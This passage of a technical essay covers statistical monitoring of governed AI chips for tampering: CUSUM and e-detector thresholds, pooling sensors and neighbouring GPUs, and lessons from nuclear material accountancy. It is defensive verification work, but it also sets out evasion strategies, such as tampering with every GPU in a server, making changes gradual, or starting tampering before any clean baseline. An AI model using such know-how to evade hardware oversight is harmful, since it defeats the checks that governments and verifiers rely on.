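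Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, found the same problem in a much less demanding setting. They designed a CUSUM for a shift of 1 and an average run length of 100. Even with baselines fitted to 1,000 readings, the average run length still varied substantially from one baseline to another. By Siegmund's formula, about one monitor in 40 would have an average run length of 75 or less. The effect is far larger in the fleet example because k is smaller and the threshold is much higher.

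Early false alarms become more common if a designer adjusts the threshold until the run length, averaged over all the baselines that could have arisen, equals the target. A few baselines happen to give extremely long run lengths and dominate that average, so the adjustment lowers the threshold.

Their alternative is to guarantee the target for most baselines, say 90% of them, using the *bootstrap*, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling data. It works as follows:

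1. Fit the baseline to the clean readings.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from those readings, with replacement, and fit a second baseline to it.
3. Treat the original readings as the truth, and calculate how far wrong a threshold based on the second sample would be.
4. Repeat many times, and raise the threshold by enough to cover the error in 90% of cases.

For chips with one-year baselines, a guarantee of this kind would raise the alarm threshold h from 152 to about 201 and the mean detection delay from 119 days to 160. The fleet's false alarms would fall from about 30 a year to three or four, nearly all from the 10% of chips that the guarantee doesn't cover. The basic method draws readings one at a time, which destroys any correlation between them, so correlated telemetry would require drawing blocks of consecutive readings instead.

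Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, prefer to avoid a separate baseline period. A *self-starting* CUSUM compares each new reading with the mean and standard deviation of all earlier readings, then updates both. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, a transformation turns these comparisons into exact standard normal residuals, and the average run length exactly matches the design. They argue that differences between individual baselines are then irrelevant, because users must collect fresh warm-up readings after every alarm, so lucky and unlucky baselines average out.

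That argument works for a factory but is weaker for governed chips. After an alarm, the verifier doesn't know whether the chip is clean, so its new readings are a poor basis for a baseline. The verifier would usually go back to the baseline measured when the chip was in trusted hands, and any error in that baseline would persist. A self-starting test also includes tampered readings in its running mean. If tampering begins after 1,000 readings, the mean will have absorbed half of the shift after another 1,000.

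### Heavy tails and the wrong spread

A distribution has *heavy tails* if extreme values are much more common than under the normal distribution. Earlier examples suggested that heavy tails do little harm when a test adds up hundreds of small contributions, but a target of one false alarm in 877 million readings is much stricter. Suppose the residuals have the right mean and standard deviation but follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model for data with occasional extreme values. Single readings above 152 would then cause about 53 false alarms a year across the fleet.

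A faulty sensor could report a power draw 152 standard deviations (1,520 watts) too high, although a GPU could never actually draw that much. Error counts can also jump by thousands. Capping every residual at 4 standard deviations prevents a single bad reading from causing an alarm by itself, and it hardly affects normally distributed data. A run of 39 capped readings would still take the total from zero past 152. The memory error that lasted 17 days on the Delta supercomputer would have pushed the total past 152 within two days.

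The spread of the residuals needs the same care as their mean. If the residuals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, the fleet has about 12 false alarms a year instead of one.

### E-detectors

Since about 2022, statisticians have developed tests that guarantee an average run length without knowing the exact distribution of normal readings. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, base theirs on a running total M that starts at zero and satisfies

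average of M at time τ ≤ average of τ

on an untampered chip, for every possible rule τ for deciding when to stop. They call any such total an *e-detector*.

M can be thought of as the money held by a gambler who stakes one new dollar at each reading on the claim that tampering has just begun. If the chip is normal, the odds are no better than fair, so whatever rule the gambler uses to decide when to stop, on average they hold no more than they have staked. If the verifier raises an alarm when M reaches b, M is at least b at every alarm, so a normal chip must run for at least b readings on average before an alarm. The verifier can therefore set b to the required average run length, 877 million for the fleet, without simulating anything.

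The most useful version has the same form as the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure:

M = L·(M + 1),

where L is the factor by which the latest reading multiplies the value of a bet. If the residuals follow a known normal distribution, L is the usual likelihood ratio and the two procedures are identical. In general, L needs only to average at most 1 on an untampered chip, given everything observed so far. Shin and colleagues list suitable choices for readings that merely stay within fixed bounds, for heavy-tailed readings, and even for readings of which an adversary has corrupted a small fraction.

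The paper's main example tracks the Cleveland Cavaliers' winning and losing margins from 2010 to 2018, assuming only that no margin would exceed 80 points and that the team was initially losing by at least one point on average. With a guaranteed average run length of 1,000 games, the test detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. This shows that the method can work on data with no obvious distribution, although the change was not subtle.

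E-detectors don't require independent readings, but the condition on L must hold after every possible history. If a residual of 2 tends to be followed by one of 1.84, as it does with a correlation of 0.92, then bets on high readings become better than fair and the guarantee fails. The verifier would still have to whiten the residuals or build the correlation into L. Research is moving toward detectors that account for such dependence. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) includes detectors for normally distributed readings with an unknown variance and for a simple two-state process in which each reading depends on the one before.

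The guarantee makes detection slower. The table gives approximate mean delays for the fleet, assuming independent hourly readings, a shift of 0.1 and at most one false alarm a year. In every row, the actual standard deviation of the tampered chip's residuals is 1.

| Test | What the test accepts as normal | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with its exact threshold | Normal distribution, mean 0, spread 1 | 119 days |
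| E-detector, Shiryaev–Roberts form | The same | 123 days |
| E-detector, CUSUM form | The same | 164 days |
| E-detector, Shiryaev–Roberts form | Spread of up to 1.2 | 175 days |
| E-detector, Shiryaev–Roberts form | Mean of up to 0.02 | 186 days |

The guarantee adds only four days to the detection time in the Shiryaev–Roberts form. The CUSUM form is slower because its guaranteed threshold is much higher than necessary and would give the fleet one false alarm every 225 years. For this reason, Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts form when no one can calculate an exact threshold.

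Most of the extra delay comes from accepting a wider range of behaviour as normal. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, proved that this cost is unavoidable. When false alarms are very rare, no test with a guaranteed average run length of γ can have a detection delay much below

ln γ / I,

where I is the average evidence per reading that distinguishes the tampered chip from the most similar behaviour that still counts as normal. If a clean chip's residuals may have a mean of up to 0.02, a shift of 0.1 stands out by only 0.08, and I falls from 0.005 to 0.0032. They also constructed a test for bounded readings that reaches this limit.

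E-detectors are convenient when the size of the shift is unknown, because the average of several e-detectors is itself an e-detector. A verifier could average three that are designed for different shifts and keep the same threshold. The average is at least a third of the largest one, so the best of the three needs at most ln 3, or about 1.1, more evidence than it would alone. For a shift of 0.1, accumulating that much extra evidence takes about nine days.

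### The chance of an early false alarm

Two monitors with the same average run length can behave very differently in their first month. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) gives the example of a test with an average run length of four that raises a false alarm at the first reading half the time and at the seventh reading otherwise.

Ramdas proved that e-detectors rule this out. With a threshold of b, the probability of a false alarm within the first t readings is at most t/b, for every t. If an observer uses the data to decide when to stop watching, the probability of a false alarm by then is at most the average watching time divided by b. The August 2026 paper's main result is the converse, that every alarm rule satisfying this second, stronger limit is equivalent to some e-detector crossing the threshold b. A designer who wants this protection therefore loses nothing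 by considering only e-detectors. The theorem does not establish which e-detector will detect tampering fastest.

The chance of any false alarm across the fleet in the first month is at most t/b, or about one in 12. This holds even if the chips tend to raise false alarms together, because the probability that at least one chip raises a false alarm can't exceed the sum of the chips' separate probabilities.

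A designer can accept more early false alarms to catch shifts that are present from the beginning sooner. Ramdas describes a test that looks only at the latest reading, has an average run length of 100, and uses a lower limit for the first reading than for later ones. The test has a 39% chance of detecting a shift of 1 at the first reading, compared with at most 9% for an e-detector with the same guaranteed run length. But it also has a 10% chance of a false alarm at that reading, and its worst-case delay is 11.5 readings instead of 10.8. Using it on the whole fleet at once would produce about 10,000 false alarms at the first reading.

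An ordinary CUSUM spreads the risk of a false alarm evenly over time if the readings are independent and the baseline is correct. This is because, as Polunchenko points out, the number of SPRTs it completes before one ends in an alarm follows a geometric distribution. A target of one false alarm a year is still only an average, so the fleet would have about a 37% chance of none in a given year and a 26% chance of two or more.

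Badly fitted baselines bring back the early false alarms. With six weeks of clean readings per chip, several thousand of the 100,000 chips would raise a false alarm in their first year. Yet the average run length across all the chips would be more than a billion times the design value, because chips whose baselines are too high would almost never raise a false alarm. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) warns that estimated limits can increase both the average run length and the probability of an early false alarm. It recommends reporting, with any claimed guarantee, how much data the baseline used and the probability that the guarantee holds.

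A verifier can also choose the threshold to give a set probability of a false alarm within a fixed period. *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) does this for a chart that monitors variance. It uses a 25% chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 samples and widens the limits because the baseline is fitted to limited data. For the fleet, the verifier might ask for a 90% chance of a year without false alarms. With exact baselines and independent hourly readings, that would raise h from 152 to about 174 and the mean detection delay from 119 days to 138.

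## Combining several sensors and neighbouring chips

The fleet monitor described above takes 119 days to detect a shift of 0.1, partly because it has only one hourly residual from each chip. The verifier can gather evidence faster by testing several measurements together, even if it can't make the shift larger.

### Adding evidence across sensors

When sensors have independent errors, their log-likelihood ratios add, just as they do for successive readings from one sensor. Suppose a chip has 25 independent sensors and tampering shifts each residual by 0.1. Each sensor adds 0.1²/2 = 0.005 to the average evidence per hour, so together they add 0.125. One sensor with a shift of 0.5 would add the same amount, because 0.5²/2 = 0.125. In general, m independent sensors, each with a shift of d, provide as much evidence as one sensor with a shift of d√m.

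With 25 times as much evidence per hour, detection is somewhat less than 25 times faster, because a test for a larger shift restarts more often and so needs a slightly higher threshold. For the fleet of 100,000 chips with one false alarm a year, Siegmund's formula gives a delay of six days instead of 119, which is about 20 times faster.

### Shared noise

Sensors on one chip are rarely independent. *Robustness of the N-CUSUM stopping rule in a Wiener disorder problem* (2014) gives the example of nearby temperature sensors, whose readings rise and fall together. In a server, warm air can raise a GPU's temperature, leakage current and fan speed all at once. If every pair of sensors has a correlation of ρ, the pooled shift is

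d·√(m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)).

With 25 sensors and a correlation of only 0.1, this is 0.27 instead of 0.5. The table shows results for other numbers of sensors, using the same fleet and target of one false alarm a year.

| Sensors, each shifted by 0.1 | Pooled shift, independent | Mean delay | Pooled shift, correlation 0.1 | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 119 days | 0.10 | 119 days |
| 5 | 0.22 | 27 days | 0.19 | 36 days |
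| 25 | 0.50 | 6 days | 0.27 | 18 days |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.6 days | 0.30 | 15 days |

Averaging cancels the noise specific to each sensor but leaves the noise they share, so the pooled shift cannot exceed d/√ρ (about 0.32 here), however many sensors are used.

Ignoring the correlation does more harm than the correlation itself. A designer who treats the 25 sensors as independent will expect their combined residual to have a standard deviation of 1, but it will be 1.84. The fleet would then have about 120,000 false alarms a year instead of one.

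Wu and Wu (2022), in *Sequential Detection of Common Change in High-dimensional Data Stream with Cross-Sectional Dependence*, simulated both situations with ten streams, using a version of the EWMA that combines all ten. They designed it for an average run length of about 1,000. When the test ignored correlation, the actual run length fell to 776 at a correlation of 0.1 and 216 at 0.5. Allowing for the correlation restored the run length but slowed detection. For a shift of 0.5 in every stream, the average delay rose from 15 readings with independent streams to 24 at a correlation of 0.1 and 58 at 0.5.

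### The general formula

Sensors may have different correlations, and tampering may shift them by different amounts. Let x be the list of residuals at one moment, μ the list of shifts that tampering would cause, and Σ the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of residuals varies together. For normally distributed readings, Fellouris and Sokolov (2014), in *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection*, give

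log-likelihood ratio = μᵀΣ⁻¹x − ½·μᵀΣ⁻¹μ.

With one sensor, this is the familiar d·x − d²/2. The pooled shift is

D = √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ).

The verifier weights each sensor's residual by its entry in Σ⁻¹μ, adds the results and divides the sum by D. This gives a single residual with a standard deviation of 1, which the verifier can put through an ordinary CUSUM with k = D/2.

Correlation can also help. Suppose two sensors have a correlation of 0.9 and tampering shifts only the first, by 0.1. The best combination is

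(x₁ − 0.9·x₂) / √(1 − 0.9²).

Tampering does not shift the second sensor's readings, but they contain most of the noise in the first sensor's, so the verifier can subtract that noise. The pooled shift is then 0.23, and the fleet's mean detection delay falls from 119 days to 25. If tampering instead shifts both sensors by 0.1, the best pooled shift is 0.103, so the second sensor adds almost nothing.

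The subtraction depends on the correlation staying the same. If a software update lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8, the combined residual's standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.4, and false alarms become more common. With 25 sensors, there are 300 correlations to estimate and keep up to date.

The weights also depend on the attack. Wu and Wu compared tests on 20 independent streams with an average run length of 1,000 and a pooled shift of 0.5. A Shiryaev–Roberts test that weighted every stream equally needed an average of 27 readings to detect a shift spread evenly across the streams, but 252 when the shift was all in one stream. Their EWMA, which requires no assumption about the pattern, needed about 94 in both cases.

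### When the affected streams are unknown

The defender doesn't know in advance which measurement streams an attack will change. Adding the log-likelihood ratios of all the streams works badly if only a few change, because each unaffected stream lowers the sum on average. Most methods therefore compute a separate CUSUM, which can't fall below zero, for each stream. They differ in how they combine these CUSUMs.

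The simplest rule, MAX, raises an alarm when any one total crosses a threshold. *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams* (Mei, 2010) introduces the SUM rule, which adds all the totals, and proves that it minimises detection delay for every possible set of affected streams as false alarms become extremely rare. At ordinary false-alarm rates, however, the totals from unaffected streams add a lot of noise. A top-r rule reduces this noise by adding only the r largest totals.

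Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, proposed a *mixture* rule, which assumes that each stream has a probability p of being affected. If a stream's evidence since a supposed starting time is E, it contributes

ln(1 − p + p·e^E).

With p = 0.1, evidence of 10 contributes 7.7 but evidence of 1 contributes only 0.16, so the rule keeps most of a strong signal and suppresses weak ones. It adds these contributions for each possible starting time and raises an alarm when the largest sum crosses a threshold. It also estimates the size of each stream's shift, so the designer doesn't have to specify it.

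Cao and Zhang (2024), in *An Adaptive Approach for Online Monitoring of Large Scale Data Streams*, compared these rules with an adaptive rule that sets r at each reading from the number of streams that seem to have changed. They simulated 100 independent streams 2,500 times, with a shift of 1 in the affected streams and an average run length of 5,000. The table gives the average detection delays, measured in readings.

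| Streams affected | MAX | SUM | Top 10 | Mixture (p = 0.1) | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.2 | 52.1 | 34.3 | 31.7 | 24.5 |
| 3 | 16.2 | 21.8 | 15.4 | 13.4 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 14.7 | 11.1 | 9.4 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 12.4 | 8.7 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 11.0 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 3.4 | 7.0 |

MAX is best when one stream changes and worst when 10 or more do. The mixture rule does well throughout, even though it is the only rule in the table that has to estimate the shift. The adaptive rule looks best for three to five streams, but some of its results are hard to believe because Cao and Zhang report a standard error of zero for 8, 10 and 20 affected streams, which would mean that nearly every simulated run ended at the same reading.

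Earlier studies with the same basic set-up agree on the other rules. In Xie and Siegmund's 500 simulations, the delays with one affected stream were 25.5 readings for MAX, 31.6 for the mixture and 53.2 for SUM. With ten affected streams, they were 12.6, 6.7 and 9.6 respectively. Liu, Zhang and Mei (2016) found in *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* that SUM took 2.0 readings when all 100 streams changed, compared with 8.7 for MAX. They also tested a rule that subtracts a constant from each stream's total, then adds up only the positive results. With a constant of 4.6, this rule took 25.2 readings for one affected stream and 8.4 for ten.

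The choice among the better rules may not matter much. In *A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection*, Moen (2025) compared six methods on 100 streams, with each method set to have about a 5% chance of a false alarm in 2,000 readings. The change affected 1, 5, 10 or all 100 streams. The methods performed similarly, except that Mei's SUM was far slower to detect large changes.

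These simulations mostly involve larger shifts than a hidden component would cause. Xie and Siegmund's mixture rule also used only the last 200 readings, too few to detect a shift of 0.1 in a single stream. *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (Cao, Xie and Gebraeel, 2015) adapts the mixture rule to changes that grow steadily. This might help detect an attacker who gradually increases a component's power draw, but a failing part can produce the same pattern.

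A verifier with a dozen measurements per chip can probably do better by listing plausible attacks and running a separate CUSUM for each. One could use replays and transfer rates to detect a splice in the PCIe connection, and another could use power and temperature to detect an added component. Each would have its own weights from the general formula. Fellouris and Sokolov prove that when a CUSUM is run for each candidate set of affected streams, the extra delay compared with knowing the correct set in advance stays bounded as false alarms become rarer.

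Watching for eight equally likely attacks instead of one would raise the evidence required for an alarm by at most ln 8, or 2.1. Accumulating this extra evidence takes 17 hours at a pooled shift of 0.5, or 17 days at 0.1. The verifier can set thresholds lower for more likely attacks and higher for less likely ones. Fellouris and Sokolov warn against setting each threshold in proportion to the attack's evidence per reading, which would make all attacks take equally long to detect. The attack with the least evidence per reading would then have the lowest threshold, and that threshold would cause most of the false alarms. Raising all the thresholds proportionally to reduce these false alarms would unnecessarily delay detection of the other attacks.

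### Neighbouring chips as controls

The subtraction that works for two sensors also works for two chips. A server commonly holds eight GPUs that share cooling air and a power supply, and in a large training job they do nearly the same work at the same time. If a hot afternoon raises the power residuals of all eight, the verifier can compare each GPU's residual with the average of the other seven, without measuring the air temperature.

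Suppose shared causes account for 90% of the variance, so that each pair of GPUs has a correlation of 0.9. The difference between one GPU's residual and the average of its seven neighbours then has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 8/7), or 0.34. If someone tampers with that GPU alone, the shift rises from 0.1 to 0.1/0.34 = 0.30 standard deviations, and the fleet's mean delay falls from 119 days to 16. If the shared causes also change slowly, subtracting them removes much of the correlation over time that lengthened the delay to six years in the earlier example.

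This comparison fails if the attacker tampers with all eight GPUs in the same way. The shift then appears in both the GPU and its neighbours, so the difference still averages zero and no amount of data will reveal the tampering. If the attacker tampers with the GPU being tested and three of its seven neighbours, four-sevenths of the shift remains and detection takes about three times as long. A cloud company or a government could easily install altered firmware on a whole site at once, so the comparison is least useful against the operators with the most control.

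Averaging the eight GPUs is no substitute, because they share most of their noise. If tampering shifts all eight by 0.1, their pooled shift is only 0.105, barely larger than a single GPU's.

Neighbours can also be poor controls because GPUs serving different customers have different workloads, and those further along the airflow receive warmer air. The verifier therefore needs a baseline for each GPU's normal difference from the others. It should refit this baseline if someone rearranges the server, but only if the chips are known to be untampered. A tampered GPU may also warm its neighbours, which reduces the difference between them.

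A verifier could therefore compare each GPU with the rest of its server, each server with the rest of its site, and each site with sites run by other operators. It should also keep testing each GPU against the baseline measured while the chip was in trusted hands. That test is slower, but it is the only one of these that could detect tampering that affects every chip in the same way.

Pooling data from a whole site might in theory reveal tampering too small to find in any one chip. If 10,000 independent chips each had a shift of 0.01 standard deviations, their pooled shift would be 1 standard deviation. With a correlation of just 0.01 between chips, the pooled shift would be only 0.1. A small error common to all the baselines, such as one caused by a driver update, would look exactly like tampering.

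The Sun Microsystems patent application *Method and apparatus for detecting multiple anomalies in a cluster of components* (Vacar, McElfresh and colleagues, 2009) describes a different approach, which monitors many components with few sensors. The system calculates how fast a sensor's signal is changing over a moving window and applies the SPRT to that rate. It can then estimate how many components have failed, for example during a stress test, without stopping the test to examine them. This method is less suitable for detecting slow tampering, because a small permanent shift changes the rate only briefly, while the window passes over it.

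### Adding a yes-or-no check

Attestation and enclosure sensors often report only a pass or a failure. Their results can go into the same total as continuous readings, because log-likelihood ratios have the same meaning whatever the type of measurement. Fellouris and Sokolov's results explicitly allow different streams to follow different kinds of distribution. If a check fails with probability q₀ on an untampered chip and q₁ on a tampered one, the evidence is

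failure: ln(q₁/q₀)

pass: ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)).

The benign failure rate q₀ largely determines how strongly a failure indicates tampering. The table is for a daily check that is assumed to fail half the time on a tampered chip, and it compares the evidence from one failure with the evidence from hourly power readings shifted by 0.1. The rates are illustrative.

| Benign failure rate per check | Evidence from one failure | Equivalent power data | Benign failures a day, 100,000 chips |
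|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.9 | 33 days | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.2 | 52 days | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.5 | 71 days | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.1 | 109 days | 0.1 |

The earlier fleet threshold of 152 corresponds to total evidence of about 15, so one failure would not trigger an alarm even in the last row. This is appropriate because the fleet would still have about 37 benign failures a year, and the verifier allows at most one false alarm. But a failure on a chip that has already accumulated evidence of 7 from its power readings would trigger an alarm at any of the three lowest benign failure rates except 1 in 1,000.

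It takes many clean checks to establish that benign failures are rare. If 100 enclosure sensors pass every daily check for a year, that is 36,500 passes, but the true rate of benign failures could still be as high as about 1 in 12,000 (at 95% confidence). A designer who assumed 1 in 1,000,000 could overstate the evidence from each failure by up to 4.4 nats.

Passing an attestation check also changes the total. In the table's example, each daily pass subtracts 0.69, while a day of power readings from a tampered chip adds only 0.12 on average. Subtracting that much is reasonable for altered firmware that attestation has an even chance of catching each day, but it would be a serious mistake for a component soldered on beside the chip, which attestation may be unable to detect at all. If it can't, q₁ equals q₀, and neither a pass nor a fail should change the total. This is another reason to run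 a separate CUSUM for each type of attack.

Repeated failures may have a single cause. At a benign failure rate of 1 in 10,000, two failures treated as independent add 17 to the total, which is enough for an alarm. But a stuck switch will fail every day until someone repairs it. After the first failure, the verifier should replace the 1 in 10,000 rate with the probability that a faulty but untampered sensor fails again, which may be close to 1. An expired certificate could likewise make thousands of chips fail attestation on the same morning.

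A harmless event can also affect both kinds of evidence. Suppose technicians open 1% of servers each month, 1% of servers show a lasting temperature change each month, and half of the openings cause such a change. If the two signals were independent, both would occur in 0.01% of servers each month, but the true figure is 0.5%. Treating them as independent would therefore make the total too high by ln 50, or 3.9. Maintenance records can explain many of these cases if the verifier can check them without relying on the operator's word.

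## Slow losses: the evidence from nuclear material accountancy

The monitors at Argonne, Sun and ByteDance watched equipment whose owners wanted to find faults. The owner of a governed chip may instead want to hide a change from the verifier, and can make it as gradual as necessary. Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem for decades, so their field is the closest precedent for a chip monitor.

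Reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent reactor fuel and extract the plutonium, are among the hardest cases for nuclear material accountancy. A large plant handles several tonnes of plutonium a year, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms, about enough for one bomb, as a *significant quantity*. According to *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014), the agency aims to detect the loss of that amount within a month if it disappears suddenly (an *abrupt* loss), and within a year of the loss starting if it disappears a little at a time over a long period (a *protracted* loss).

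### Balancing the books

Cameras and seals cannot cover all of a plant's pipes, valves and tanks, so inspectors also check its books, much as an auditor checks a bank's. At the end of each balance period, the operator compares the plutonium that should be in the plant with the plutonium measured there. The difference is the *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

MUF = opening inventory + inputs − outputs − closing inventory.

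Suppose a plant starts the week with 450 kilograms, receives 251, sends out 251 as product and waste, and measures 447 at the end. Its MUF is 3 kilograms.

Even an honest plant rarely gets exactly zero. Every measurement has some error, clerks make mistakes, and plutonium sticks in the equipment (as *holdup*) or leaves in waste that is hard to measure. The inspector has to decide whether the MUF is too large for measurement error to explain. If those errors give the MUF a standard deviation of σ, an alarm threshold of 1.645σ has a 5% false-alarm probability. The chance of detecting a loss of M kilograms is then

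Φ(M/σ − 1.645),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For a 95% chance of detection, M has to be 3.29σ.

Plants traditionally close a balance once or twice a year. Measurement error is typically 1% of throughput, so for a plant that handles 8 tonnes a year, the annual MUF has a standard deviation of about 80 kilograms, ten times a significant quantity.

*Near-real-time accountancy* instead closes a balance every few days while the plant is running. James Lovett, a former IAEA official, explained in Physics and Society (1990) that this is feasible because most of the plutonium in the process sits in buffer tanks, where instruments can measure its volume and concentration. *Statistical analysis and Kalman filtering applied to nuclear materials accountancy* (Annibal, 1990) dates the first experiments at commercial plants to 1980, at Tokai in Japan and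 Dounreay in Scotland.

A five-day balance has much smaller errors than a yearly one because much less plutonium passes through the plant. For one large model plant, the standard deviation of a five-day MUF is 4 kilograms. An inspector would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 13 kilograms within a single period, but a diverter could take smaller amounts over several periods.

### The diverter's best strategy

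*On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* (Avenhaus and Jaech, 1981) showed that more frequent balances do not make the worst-case loss easier to detect, although early supporters of near-real-time accountancy had hoped they would help with every loss. *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) presents the argument as a game. The inspector chooses a test with a fixed false-alarm probability, and the diverter, who wants to remove M kilograms in total, chooses how much to take in each of n periods.

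For any one pattern of losses, the best test follows from the formula for combining several sensors. If μ is the list of losses and Σ is the covariance matrix of the balances, the inspector weights each period's MUF by its entry in Σ⁻¹μ and adds the results. The diverter, expecting this, picks the pattern that makes the best test as weak as possible:

μ = M·Σe / (eᵀΣe),

where e is a list of n ones. In other words, the diverter takes from each period an amount proportional to the covariance between that period's MUF and the total. If every balance has similar errors, this means taking nearly the same amount each time.

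For this pattern, Σ⁻¹μ has the same value in every period, so the best test gives every balance equal weight and adds up the MUFs. In that sum, each period's closing inventory cancels the next period's opening inventory, leaving the traditional single balance for the whole time. The inspector therefore gets the best guaranteed chance of detection by ignoring every intermediate inventory.

Neither side can improve on this outcome. If the inspector tests the total, the chance of detection is Φ(M/σ − 1.645) however the diverter divides the loss, where σ is now the standard deviation of the total. If the diverter uses the pattern above, no other test with the same false-alarm probability is more likely to detect the loss.

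The drawback is that the inspector learns nothing until the end. Avenhaus and colleagues considered a loss of 19.9 kilograms over two balance periods, which the overall balance would detect 95% of the time. The inspector could instead test the first MUF when it becomes available, then test the second after subtracting the part that the first one predicts. This detects the loss about 99.9% of the time if the diverter takes everything in the second period, but only 88% of the time if they take half in each. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* states in its abstract that no procedure can be both the most sensitive and the most timely.

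The same reasoning applies to chips. A verifier who checks each chip's power every hour can catch a sudden change much sooner than one who compares yearly averages. But if an attacker chooses the tampering pattern that is hardest to detect, hourly checks do not raise the guaranteed chance of detection by the end of the year.

### Sixty balances at a model plant

The Karlsruhe study worked out what this means for a plant that processes 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year, containing 10 tonnes of plutonium. Each working day, the plant receives three batches of dissolved fuel, with about 17 kilograms of plutonium in each, and produces two 25-kilogram batches of product. About 450 kilograms are in process at any time. The plant closes a balance every five working days, and the study covered 60 balances, or a year and a half at 200 working days a year.

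Avenhaus and colleagues assumed that each input measurement has a random error of 1%, which differs for every batch, and a systematic error of 1%, which stays the same throughout. For product measurements, both errors are 0.2%. The table breaks down the standard deviation of the MUF using their data. The last column shows the result if the operator recalibrates the instruments after every balance, so that each period has an independent systematic error.

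| Source of error | One balance | Total of 60 balances | Total of 60, recalibrated each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening and closing inventories | 3.0 kg | 3.0 kg | 3.0 kg |
| Random errors in inputs and outputs | 0.7 kg | 5.2 kg | 5.2 kg |
| Systematic errors in inputs and outputs | 2.6 kg | 154 kg | 20 kg |
| All sources | 4.0 kg | 154 kg | 21 kg |

Within a single balance, the systematic error is slightly smaller than the inventory error. Over 60 balances, the systematic error becomes almost the only one that matters, because it does not average out. The inventory error does not grow, because the intermediate inventories cancel.

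The study compared six tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm over the 60 periods. Three use the MUFs directly. One checks only the total at the end, another checks the running total after every balance, and the third is a CUSUM with its reference value k set to zero.

The other three tests use *transformed balances*, which are the errors in predicting each MUF from all the earlier ones. Successive MUFs are correlated for two reasons. If the operator overestimates the inventory at the end of a period, that period's MUF comes out too low and the next one too high. A systematic error pushes all of them in the same direction. The transformation removes both correlations, so it is a more elaborate version of the whitening described earlier for telemetry. One test checks each transformed balance separately, another is a CUSUM that detects both rises and falls, and the last compares a standardised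 running total with a limit that widens over time.

The table gives the probability of detecting each of three patterns of loss. For the overall balance, this probability depends only on the total loss, so the values in the last two columns follow from the formula above.

| Test | 50 kg over all 60 periods | 500 kg over all 60 periods | 50 kg over periods 11–50 | 50 kg in two bursts of six periods |
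|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall balance | 9% | 94% | 9% | 9% |
| Running total of MUFs | 9% | 90% | 7% | 9% |
| CUSUM on MUFs | 9% | 94% | 9% | 9% |
| Each transformed balance | 5% | 22% | 25% | over 99% |
| CUSUM on transformed balances | 5% | 26% | 96% | over 99% |
| Running total of transformed balances | 5% | 50% | 89% | 98% |

In the first two columns, the diverter uses the worst-case pattern, which for this plant means spreading the loss almost exactly evenly over time. No test detects a loss of 50 kilograms, or six significant quantities, more than 9% of the time. The tests on transformed balances detect it about 5% of the time, no more often than they raise false alarms. Even a loss of 500 kilograms usually escapes the CUSUM on transformed balances, though the overall balance usually reveals it.

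The ranking reverses if the diverter waits for ten periods and stops after the fiftieth. The CUSUM on transformed balances then detects a loss of 50 kilograms 96% of the time, while the overall balance still detects it only 9% of the time. With the same timing, the CUSUM detects a loss of 40 kilograms 81% of the time and a loss of 30 kilograms 55% of the time.

### Why a clean start matters

A diverter who spreads 50 kilograms over all 60 periods takes 0.83 kilograms in each. The systematic error has a standard deviation of 2.6 kilograms per period, so it could easily produce the same excess in every balance. The sequence of balances would look the same if the plant were honest and its instruments were wrong by 0.83 kilograms a week.

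If the first ten periods are clean, the test can use their average MUF to estimate the systematic error to within about 0.4 kilograms per period. When the diverter then starts taking 1.25 kilograms per period, the MUFs rise above that estimate.

A simple calculation with the study's data shows how much this helps. An inspector could add up the MUFs for periods 11 to 50 and subtract four times the total for periods 1 to 10, which cancels any constant systematic error. The remaining errors have a standard deviation of 17 kilograms instead of 154, so this crude comparison would detect the 50-kilogram loss 91% of the time. The CUSUM does slightly better, even though it isn't given the dates of the loss. If the diverter had taken the same amount in every period from the start, the subtraction would have cancelled the loss too.

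Lovett's article describes Page's test (CUSUM) as checking whether the slope of the cumulative MUF is changing. When applied to transformed balances, the test can therefore detect a change in the rate of loss but miss a steady loss. In another of the study's patterns, the diverter takes 50 kilograms over periods 1 to 40, then stops. The CUSUM detects this more than 99% of the time, but on average not until around period 50. For the first 40 periods the loss looks like a systematic error, and the alarm is triggered when that apparent error disappears, so a diverter who never stopped would probably have escaped detection.

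When the clean period is longer, the alarm can come while the loss is still going on. If the diverter takes the 50 kilograms over periods 21 to 60, the alarm comes on average in period 31 or 32, about 50 working days after the diversion starts.

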